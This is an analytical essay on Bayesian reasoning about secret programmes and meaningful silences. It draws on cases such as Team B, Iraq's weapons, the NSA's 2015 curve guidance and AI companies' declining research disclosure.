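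A large programme is harder to keep secret than a small one. Suppose each insider has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing it in any year. With 5,000 insiders, the chance of exposure is about 5% a year, and the secret has a 40% chance of lasting eighteen years, roughly the time between the 1971 edict and Pasechnik's defection. With 50 insiders, it has a 99% chance. An analyst who suspects a large masked programme should therefore lower her estimate of the probability that it exists a little for every year nobody talks. She can conclude much less from silence about a small one.

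A government can also hide a secret by giving the same answer to everyone. British authorities commonly "neither confirm nor deny" that a person is an informer. *To 'Neither Confirm Nor Deny'* (2017), by the British legal charity JUSTICE, explains why the answer has to be uniform. If the government denied that one person was an agent, its refusal to comment on the next person would immediately make people suspect that he was one.

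This is the same unravelling as with Grossman's apple boxes, except that lives are at stake. Suppose somebody asks the government about 1,000 people, 20 of whom are agents. If the government refuses to comment on every one of them, the probability that any given person is an agent stays at 2%. If it clears 900 of the 980 who are not agents, the probability for each of the remaining 100 rises to 20%. Reddit's chief executive had a similar problem when he refused to say what had happened to the company's warrant canary, because the company had answered the same question the year before.

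A policy of uniform refusal does almost no harm to the concealer, but it can harm other people. The inquest into the murder of Liam Paul Thompson in Northern Ireland opened in 1995. Deb, Murray and Tan (2025), in *Legacy Issues*, blame much of the delay in such cases on successive governments' blanket use of the policy. When the coroner in the Thompson inquest decided to release two short summaries of secret material, the government went to court, arguing that even these would confirm or deny the involvement of informers (UK Supreme Court, *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State*). The judges ruled unanimously that neither summary should be released (UK Supreme Court, *Press Summary*).

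Each exception weakens the policy. In a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, MI5 conceded that it had obtained communications data. The claimants then challenged further reliance on the policy, and more disclosures followed in October 2025.

### When concealment explains everything

An observer who has learned how well activity can be hidden may start to suspect concealment everywhere. She then treats traces of a programme as confirmation that it exists, and a lack of traces as confirmation that the other side hides it well. The clearest example in an official document comes from the Cold War.

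In 1976 the director of the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, produce estimates of Soviet strategy to compete with the agency's own. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, and the CIA deliberately picked members who took a gloomier view than its own analysts. One dispute was over whether the Soviet Union could find American nuclear-missile submarines in the open ocean. The official estimates gave it little chance of doing so within ten years. Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), argued in reply that the Soviets had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on ways of detecting submarines other than by sound, such as magnetic sensors and the study of wakes.

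No such system had appeared. Team B wrote that, given all that spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some and would deploy more in the next few years.

The likelihood ratio cannot support that step. As in Strevens's fossil hunt, the search was certain to find nothing if there was nothing to find, so finding nothing could only lower the probability of deployment or leave it unchanged. The figures below are invented.

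| | Before looking | After seeing no system |
|---|---|---|
| No working system | 60 | 60 |
| Deployed, and Americans would see it | 30 | 0 |
| Deployed and hidden | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |
| Share with any deployed system | 40% | 14% |
| Share with a hidden system | 10% | 14% |

The bottom row shows why the mistake is tempting. When nobody sees a system, a hidden one becomes more likely because a visible one has been ruled out, even though the chance that any system exists falls from 40% to 14%. Team B focused on the possibility of a hidden system and overlooked the simplest explanation for seeing none, which was that the research had not worked.

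The panel's other arguments on this subject were better. It complained that the official estimates made firm ten-year forecasts about technologies that American analysts admitted they did not understand well, and it concluded only that the chance of Soviet success was above zero. The Soviets also built a wake detector called SOKS and fitted it to attack submarines, according to the blog GeoGarage (2017). But following a wake is a much smaller achievement than searching an ocean for missile submarines, and a good guess does not make the reasoning behind it sound. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B for warning analysts against assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans.

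American intelligence made a similar error about Iraq in 2002, with far greater consequences. That October, a National Intelligence Estimate asserted that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no such stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The *Case Study* on Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, is unusually specific about how analysts treated missing evidence.

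The analysts began with a reasonable premise, that Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had not accounted for its old stocks. The commission found that over time they came to presume Iraq had the weapons and to require proof that it did not. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had already raised the possibility that analysts assumed anything not proved destroyed still existed.

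Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. It would have said this whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed analysts' confidence in either explanation. Analysts called it a cover story and treated it as support for their view. They largely set aside evidence that the tubes were for rockets: their dimensions and material exactly matched those of tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

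They did the same with other evidence. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation. Satellite images from 2001 contradicted a defector known as Curveball, who had described mobile germ factories. Analysts put the discrepancy down to Iraqi deception, but Curveball had made the story up. Between June 2000 and January 2003, technical sensors produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons. None contained a definitive sign of weapons activity, and the reports had little influence on the estimates.

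According to the WMD Commission, the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". They let every possible observation raise the probability that Iraq had weapons, which violates Bayes' rule because the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the prior. They also counted deception twice. Iraq's record of hiding things was already part of the reason for thinking it had weapons, and analysts then took each failed search as further proof of how well it was hiding them.

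The lack of traces had some influence on analysts until a false report cancelled it. A senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a programme. Then Curveball claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons. The specialists reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding those, it was probably doing the same with chemical weapons.

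Soviet officials made the same mistake about the United States. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and American and foreign journalists watched the stocks being destroyed. In 1972 a Soviet delegation toured a former weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the American programme was continuing. According to Zilinskas, the theory was that the Americans had closed the government laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies.

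American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that false stories planted by American operatives helped convince Soviet leaders that the programme had survived in secret, and may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Some of the suspicion was probably convenient for Soviet biologists and generals, who could use it to win funding. But it was very hard to refute, because both empty and busy laboratories were consistent with a secret programme.

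### Allowing for deception without assuming it

Some deceivers are real, and analysts have been badly wrong about them. In November 1990 American intelligence had detected no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War it discovered that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone had thought. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected and revealed that Iraq had fooled the inspectors too. Dawn's *How proof became a burden* argues that these shocks decisively changed how intelligence agencies treated the burden of proof. Kamal also said that he had ordered Iraq's usable stocks destroyed, but this part of his account made less of an impression.

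Both the complacency of 1990 and the suspicion of 2002 come from leaving out a number. Let c be the probability that a real programme is hidden well enough to defeat a particular search, and p_d the chance that the search would find one that is not. If the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of

1 − p_d × (1 − c)

In 1990 analysts reasoned as if c were close to 0, which would make finding nothing strong evidence of absence. In 2002 they reasoned as if c were 1 or even higher. At c = 1 the search is useless and the ratio is 1. No value of c takes the ratio above 1, so an empty search is never evidence of guilt, however skilled the deceiver.

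Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance of a programme, and sets c at 0.5 and p_d at 0.9. An empty search lowers her estimate to 45%. If she thinks the deceivers are much more capable and sets c at 0.9, it falls only to 58%. She should base c on evidence independent of the empty search, such as defectors' accounts of how earlier deceptions worked, or the record of similar searches against similar governments.

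Repeating the same search achieves little. With c at 0.5, a second empty search lowers her estimate only from 45% to 43%, because nearly all the programmes that the first one missed are well hidden from that method. A different kind of search, with a 60% chance of catching whatever the first one missed, would lower it from 45% to 25% if it also found nothing. Similarly, in the search for Air France 447, passing the hydrophones over a dead beacon again would not have made it audible.

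Before she looks, she should also write down what would make her less suspicious and check that she could plausibly observe it. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only a specific statement from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. That condition was hardly fair when intelligence officers were treating sources who denied the weapons as part of the deception. She can test her own conditions by estimating how probable each possible observation would be with a programme and without one, then seeing which observations would count against a programme.

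The commission recommended teams licensed to be "troublesome", but said they must not argue only for a harder line, as it thought Team B had. Someone working alone can do the equivalent by making the best case that the source is telling the truth. According to the commission, American analysts never seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have given up his weapons while keeping others guessing, although he had reasons to do both. He wanted relief from sanctions, and he also wanted to look strong.

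The most useful traces are those that a deceiver would find very hard to fake. An operator can imitate a carrier's radio in an afternoon, which is far easier than putting a false carrier in a harbour. Similarly, a laboratory can publish minor papers more easily than it can keep well-known specialists travelling, teaching and answering detailed questions about their current work while they secretly do something else. If a specialist working in secret could keep up a full public life only 10% of the time, and an innocent one does so 70% of the time, seeing a full public life lowers the odds of a secret programme by a factor of seven.

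Some concealment will still succeed. Biopreparat kept its secret for most of two decades, and an analyst who followed all this advice in 1980 might have found nothing in the journals to move her far from her prior. In such a case her decision has to rest on the prior and on how much harm a mistake would do. In the first week of December 1941, American patrol planes searched the sea to the south and west of Hawaii but not to the north. Kimmel could have justified a few flights north without believing the carriers were there, as long as he had aircraft to spare and there was a small chance that he was wrong about Japan's plans.

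## Meaning assigned after the fact

After Pearl Harbor, the carriers' radio silence looked like a warning the Americans should have acted on, though until then it had been one more gap like the earlier ones Kimmel later described to Congress. An analyst is retrofitting when she gives a silence its meaning only after she knows or suspects the outcome. She need not be dishonest to do this, because she has many silences to choose from and can pick one that fits the outcome, then set its likelihoods so that it seems to have been evidence for it all along.

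### Many silences to choose from

Suppose an agency watches 200 research groups that average four papers a year each. Under the Poisson model each has a 1.8% chance of an empty year, so the agency should expect 3.6 silent groups a year even if nobody is hiding anything. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.018)^200 = 97%

If the papers are as clustered as in the earlier example, with a 20% chance of an empty year, it should expect 40 silences. If it tracks talks, patents, job advertisements and replies to letters as well as papers, and each of the five has a 1.8% chance of an empty year, it should expect 18.

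News that some group has gone quiet is therefore almost no evidence that one of the 200 has a secret programme. If one group had a programme that would silence it with probability 0.8, the chance of at least one silent group would rise only from 97.4% to 99.5%, a likelihood ratio of 1.02.

A particular group's silence is much better evidence about that group. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.018, or 44, regardless of how many other groups the agency watches. But if only one group in 1,000 has a programme, a ratio of 44 raises the probability that the silent group has one to only 4%. An analyst who starts from the silent group, then decides that it always seemed a likely candidate and gives it a prior of 10%, will get 83%.

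Statisticians often handle many comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the probability threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 groups at about 5%, the agency would flag only silences with a probability of 0.05/200, or 0.00025, or less. A group that averages four papers a year would have to publish nothing for about 25 months to be flagged.

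### Choosing with the outcome in view

Once an analyst knows the outcome, she can easily find an absence that seems to point to it. For example, she might read in a newspaper that a laboratory has a secret defence contract, then go back through her files and see that it posted no job advertisements that spring. If she could check twenty features of each laboratory, and each feature had an independent 5% chance of an odd gap, she would find at least one gap at 64% of laboratories with no secret contract. She would therefore probably have found a clue whichever laboratory the newspaper had named.

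Histories are selective in the same way. People remember Flerov's inference because he was right about the bomb, but nobody has counted the scientists who drew similar conclusions from other gaps and were wrong.

The search need not be deliberate. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, argues that a researcher who runs a single test can have the same problem as one who runs dozens and reports the best. A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. If other data would have led her to make different choices, such as which cases to exclude or which groups to compare, the usual calculation is wrong, even if she ran only one analysis and had her hypothesis from the start.

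An analyst who suspects a laboratory might notice that its papers on one topic stopped in June, count the papers on that topic since then, and calculate a 2% probability that an innocent laboratory would show such a gap. But if those papers had continued and a senior scientist had disappeared from the author lists, she would have counted that scientist's papers instead. If there are six such patterns she could have noticed, each with an independent 2% chance of appearing in an innocent laboratory, the chance that at least one appears is 11%. She does only one of the six calculations because she has no reason to do the others.

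### Hindsight and the likelihoods

Hindsight also changes how probable people think an outcome was. Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who first demonstrated this experimentally, recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his work. Wohlstetter showed how critics blamed Kimmel for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack.

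In the first experiment of *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event. One account described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. For four other groups, the account ended by reporting that one of the outcomes had happened, with a different outcome for each group.

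Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Students who believed that either kind of stalemate had happened also rated it about 15 percentage points more likely. The four groups' estimates for the outcomes they believed had happened add up to 171%, although only one outcome could occur.

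Students also rated how relevant each detail in the account was, and their ratings depended on which ending they had read. This may be the more worrying result for an analyst, because a gap she would have ignored can start to look important once she knows of an outcome it could explain.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. In a third, he asked students to predict the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and they overestimated the probability those students would give it.

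Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations, but Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not. The effect is probably real, since a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found an average of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies, but its size evidently varies with the task and the people.

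Modest shifts in two likelihoods can greatly change their ratio. Suppose an analyst would have said beforehand that the probability of a silence was 0.6 with a programme and 0.3 without one, a ratio of 2. After hearing that there may be a programme, she puts the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.1, a ratio of 8. With a prior of 10%, her estimate that a programme exists rises to 47% instead of 18%.

### What the NSA left out in 2015

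A well-documented case of reading meaning into an omission involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also advises on protecting American ones. The NSA had promoted elliptic-curve cryptography since the 1990s. In this system, a user multiplies a point P on a curve by a secret number ℓ to get a second point, Q. P and Q can be public, but computing ℓ from them should be impractical. The best general method in the open literature takes about √n steps on a curve with about n points. For P-256, a standard curve with about 2^256 points, that is 2^128 steps, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security.

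In 2005 the NSA put P-256 and a larger curve, P-384, on Suite B, its list of algorithms for protecting government information up to Top Secret. In August 2015 it announced that it would move to new quantum-resistant algorithms, and it advised anyone who had not adopted Suite B against "making a significant expenditure" to do so. P-256 had also disappeared from the list without explanation. Yet the NSA allowed RSA, an older system it had been trying to retire, with 3,072-bit keys. The agency had also taken little part in discussions about new curves.

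Koblitz and Menezes (2015, updated 2018) collected the theories that followed in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. Koblitz is one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, so he had some reason to defend it, but he and Menezes give arguments for and against most of the theories. They dismiss carelessness at once, because the NSA drafts such statements sentence by sentence and barely changed this one when people asked for clarification.

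| Theory | Koblitz and Menezes's view | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA wanted government users to save their money for quantum-resistant systems, as an official explained | Possible for agencies, but senseless for companies | Modest support |
| It had planted weak curves in the 1990s | Highly implausible | Strong evidence against |
| It knew a faster attack that weakened P-256 but left P-384 safe | Conceivable | Partial support, unconfirmed |
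| It could break RSA | Speculative | Some evidence against |
| It could break the quantum-resistant systems | Unlikely | Some evidence against |
| It knew that a quantum computer was close | Leaked documents suggest otherwise | Evidence against |
| It wanted Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | No verdict | None either way |
| It wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Snowden scandal | Suggested by how few experts it consulted | None either way |

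The NSA's later actions give some support to the official explanation. According to *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the agency's current guidelines allow only quantum-resistant algorithms for general use. This also counts against the theory that the NSA could break these algorithms, since it would be unlikely to require its own government to use systems it knew to be weak. But the NSA would also have hurried to adopt the new algorithms if it secretly distrusted elliptic curves, so the change does little to show whether the official explanation or the theory of a faster attack is correct.

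The theory of planted curves concerned the "seeds" that the NSA had used to generate the standard curves and had published without saying where they came from. A one-way function turned each seed into a curve, so nobody could pick a weak curve and work back to its seed, but the NSA could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that if the NSA could break one in 2^40 of the apparently sound curves, it would have had to try about 2^48 seeds. There would also have been about 2^209 such weak curves, yet outsiders had found no sign of them in almost two decades.

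In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves to timestamps (*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Valsorda checked the result with a separate program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The NSA had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Two years contain only about 2^26 seconds, so the NSA had far fewer starting points than it would probably have needed to search for weak curves. Someone skipped about half of the valid seeds, and nobody has worked out why, but that leaves little room for manipulation.

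Until then, the best story, based on recollections, was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke about two colleagues deserving a raise. That story was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about memories like Golovin's.

### Rereading 2015 in 2026

According to the theory of a faster attack, the NSA knew how to solve the elliptic-curve problem in n^(1/3) steps instead of n^(1/2). P-256 would then have only about 85 bits of security, and P-384 would have the 128 that people had expected of P-256. That would explain why the NSA dropped P-256 and kept P-384. Koblitz and Menezes noted that researchers had published an n^(1/3) method in 2013, but that it needed too much precomputation to be useful in practice. They also offered an innocent explanation, that P-256 might fall to ordinary attacks within a few decades.

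On 2 December 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. It accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as temporary measures, which is some evidence that it cannot break RSA of that size. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) relayed an unconfirmed rumour of an attack that would reduce P-256 to 85 bits. The discoverers have not named the affected algorithms, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) noted that no public paper explained what was wrong with P-256.

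Two days after the announcement, Wang (2026) argued in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the missing P-256 had been a clue. The argument is partly reasonable, because Koblitz and Menezes had written the theory down years earlier and it predicted which curve would survive. But their catalogue also included theories about breaks of RSA, breaks of quantum-resistant systems, and a secret quantum computer, so almost any major news in cryptography would have matched one of them.

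Wang's other clues are more open to interpretation. The 2015 list required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA, and Wang takes this as a sign that the NSA distrusted elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes described the same mismatch as a possible sign that the NSA could break RSA. In that case, it could steer the American government to P-384 and hope that everyone else stayed with RSA.

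People have also read different meanings into the NSA's resistance to hybrid systems, which combine an elliptic curve with a quantum-resistant algorithm. Wang recalls that people once took it as a hint that the NSA expected the new algorithms to be weak, and proposes that the agency thought the curves were not worth including. Valsorda thinks the agency simply wanted to avoid complexity, since it accepted a hybrid in December when speed mattered more. An observation that people can fit equally well to opposite theories has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them, so it gives little reason to favor either.

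The base rate of innocent omissions also matters. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so it leaves out many sound ones. Removing an algorithm it used to recommend is more unusual, but it has happened for different reasons. Koblitz and Menezes mention that the NSA changed a hash function in 1995 without giving a reason, and that a decade later outsiders found an attack that worked on the original version but not the new one. In 2008 the NSA dropped a key-agreement method from Suite B, presumably because of patents. People who suspect secret knowledge tend to cite the 1995 case and not the 2008 one.

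If the rumour proves true, it will be reasonable to think the NSA more likely to have known, but only because the prior will have risen. Suppose that in 2015 an analyst saw a 10% chance that a practical n^(1/3) attack existed and a 20% chance that the NSA had found it if it did, for a combined prior of 2%. She judged the removal of P-256 three times as likely if the NSA knew as if it did not, which raised her estimate to 6%. Proof that the attack exists would raise the prior to 20%, and the same ratio of 3 would then give 43%. If she also raised the ratio to 15, she would get 79%, and most of the extra 36 points would come from hindsight.

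Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes the technical chief of Britain's cyber security agency as saying that the discovery "is new". But if the NSA had kept such an attack secret for a decade, he might not have known about it, or might have known and still called the discovery new.

### Registering silences in advance

An analyst can guard against assigning meaning to a silence after the fact by writing down, before the period begins, which silences will count as evidence and how much. An entry might read: "No paper on isotope separation by anyone on the 2026 staff list, submitted between January and December 2027. Probability 0.6 if there is a programme, 0.1 if there is not." If the silence occurs, the likelihood ratio is 6. If it does not, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and she has to lower her estimate that a programme exists.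 She should date the entry and give a copy to someone else, so that she cannot quietly change it later.

She then logs every silence that meets one of her definitions, including those that lead to nothing. She can use the log to test the denominator without uncovering any secrets, because nearly all of the groups are presumably innocent. If she predicted that 1.8% of 200 groups would fall silent and 11 of them did, the true rate is nearer 5.5%. A silence to which she had assigned a ratio of 44 should then have a ratio of about 15.

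If a silence needs a new estimate, someone who does not know the outcome should make it. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that telling people to ignore the outcome is not enough. The analyst can remove names and dates from a description of the silence, mix it with descriptions of several others from the log, and ask a colleague to give two likelihoods for each. The colleague then cannot tell which silence has become important.

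Finally, she scores her forecasts once the answers are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability she gave and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose she gave each of ten silences a 40% chance of hiding a programme, and one of them did. Her score is (9 × 0.16 + 0.36)/10, or 0.18. If she had said 10% each time, it would have been 0.09. But if she had kept only the case that turned out to be real, a forecast of 100% would have scored best, and she would have concluded that she should be more suspicious.

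The truth about secret programmes may take decades to emerge, so she should also make forecasts that she can score sooner. She might estimate the chance that a silent group will publish again within a year, or that a missing specialist will turn up at another employer. These forecasts show whether she understands why groups usually go quiet, though they do not directly test her judgement of secrecy.

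### Silences that nobody foresaw

One objection is that the most revealing silence may be one nobody thought to list in advance. An analyst who ignored everything outside her list would miss it, so she should use silences she notices only afterward, but give them less weight.

She begins by asking how many other patterns would have struck her as equally suspicious. Call the total k, including the one she noticed, and suppose that each has a probability p of arising by chance, independently of the others. Without a programme, the chance that she would notice at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a programme would produce the pattern she noticed with probability 0.8 and leave the others to chance. The chance of noticing at least one is then 1 − 0.2 × (1 − p)^(k − 1), and the discounted likelihood ratio is

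[1 − 0.2 × (1 − p)^(k − 1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^k]

With p at 1.8% and a prior of 10%, the results are:

| Equally striking patterns (k) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 83% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 51% |
| 20 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 11% |

Nobody can count k exactly, and an analyst who has just found an exciting pattern will probably set it too low. To get a rough minimum, she can ask colleagues who have not heard about the pattern which silences at that laboratory would worry them, and count the distinct answers. If a k of 5 and a k of 20 lead to different conclusions, she should report both. The discount matters much less for a pattern that would almost never arise by chance. If p is one in 100,000, the ratio is still about 800 even with 100 equally striking patterns.

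She can also record what the new pattern predicts and wait. If a laboratory's job advertisements stopped in spring because it had begun secret work, she might expect its specialists to withdraw from conferences in the autumn. She writes down that prediction and its likelihoods in the summer. If the specialists do withdraw, their silence counts at the full likelihood ratio she gave it, because she chose it as evidence before she knew whether it would occur.

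## How much AI companies have stopped publishing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have a reputation for publishing less than they used to. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish more openly because these companies were sharing less of their research. An analyst has to define "publishing less" before asking why it happened. A company can publish fewer papers, or the same number with less detail about how it builds its models. It can stop releasing training code or a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. It can also say less about what its models can do. Each of these can change without the others, and some companies have become more open in one way and less open in another.

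### Papers

For years AI was an exception to the long decline of corporate science. Large technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (February 2024). In *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen compared companies by their papers, citations, largest training runs and contributions to new algorithms. They found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations behind large language models, while leading Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu had less impact by many of the measures. Outsiders could make this comparison only because the companies had published their innovations, and anyone who repeated it today would miss the ones they have since left unpublished.

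Semafor reported that the race to sell AI products after the release of ChatGPT led the top companies to ask employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

The share of AI conference papers with an industry author began to fall before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the race that followed cannot be the only cause. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) measures this share among empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. It peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen notably by 2024, though it was still higher than in 2014.

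Industry papers used to share code less often than academic papers, but from 2018 those that did appear began to document their experiments more thoroughly. This may be because companies now publish fewer papers, and the ones that remain come from more careful teams. An analyst who looked only at the quality of documentation would have concluded that industry was becoming more open.

*Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) compares papers that use AI models from 2018–2022 with those from 2023–2025, across many scientific fields. Industry involvement roughly halved in computer science. By geography, it fell significantly in both the United States and China, and fell most among international collaborations within the Global North, from 41.3% of papers to 31.0%.

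Both works measure industry's share of papers, which can fall even as the number of industry papers rises. If the total number of papers in that last group had grown by a third, companies would have contributed to as many papers at 31.0% as they did at 41.3%. If the total had doubled, they would have contributed to 50% more. AI research has grown very quickly since 2022, mostly because so many academics have taken it up, so the falling shares are weak evidence that companies write fewer papers.

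Counts by company suggest less of a decline. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* ranks companies by the number of AI articles that list them as an affiliation in OpenAlex, a free index of scientific literature. It covers the five years to 2025 and compares them with the previous five. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft rank highest, and several Chinese companies are catching up quickly. Poleg notes that the ranking doesn't measure research quality or employees' total output, and that OpenAlex sometimes revises its affiliations.

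Five-year totals can also hide a recent halt. A company might publish 100 papers a year from 2016 to 2020, 200 a year for the next three years, and 50 a year in 2024 and 2025. Its five-year total would rise from 500 to 700, or 40%, even though it would now be publishing a quarter of what it did at its peak. The total for a company as large as Alphabet can hide a halt in one subject, since papers on medical imaging and chip design count the same as papers on training language models.

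At selected conferences, American papers on responsible AI, a category that includes alignment, bias and interpretability, fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report. The Index describes the reversal as consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. That lead may explain the Chinese rise, but it hardly explains why American output halved in one year. The figures also include papers from universities, so they cannot show how much of the American drop came from companies.

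### Details of how models are built

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, was a turning point in what papers disclosed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and listed the sources of its training data. The GPT-4 report presented test results at length, but OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the make-up of the training data and the training method.

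Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most systematic measure of such disclosures. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many uses. The Index scores their developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Where the information came from |
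|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public sources that the Index team searched |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Mostly reports that developers prepared for the Index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Reports from seven companies and the team's own searches for six |

The first two averages come from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the third comes from the 2025 paper. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the latest average as 41.

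These averages are not directly comparable from year to year. In 2024 the team began asking developers to report to it, which probably turned up information that a search would have missed. In 2025 it added new indicators and tightened several old ones. It also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall from 58.

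The scores of individual companies are better evidence. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, and the other four lost fewer than ten each. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, improved considerably, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. All nine faced the same stricter indicators. These could plausibly lower a company's score by a few points, but they would have had to affect Meta unusually strongly to explain its 29-point loss.

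Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the company did not prepare a report in 2025, so the team may have overlooked something that Mistral would have pointed out. Anthropic did not prepare one either, but it lost fewer than ten points. Meta's score corresponds to a visible gap, since the company released its Llama 4 models without a technical report, as Stanford University (2025) noted. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 (a short document describing the model and its tests), but it was late.

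Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators for basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

The 2026 AI Index found much the same. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter summary, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading laboratories have stopped reporting theirs. The reported counts therefore cover only the developers that still disclose them, and don't show that models have stopped growing. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, has kept rising.

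Digital Today reports that the Index also found that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose the amount of training data or the training time for their latest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 major models of 2025, or 84%, without training code. The training code figure covers only one year, so it doesn't show whether companies used to release code more often.

### Weights without methods

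Chinese developers are much more willing to release weights. Most Chinese laboratories publish both code and weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). DeepSeek also still publishes papers describing its models. The Hoover Institution (2026) counts 356 authors across seven foundational DeepSeek papers, the latest of which cover V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

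DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights, yet both scored below average on the Transparency Index. Weights let anyone run a model, adapt it and look for flaws, but they do not reveal what data the developer trained it on or how. On average, the five developers with open weights still outscored the eight without, so developers that release weights do tend to be more transparent, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are exceptions.

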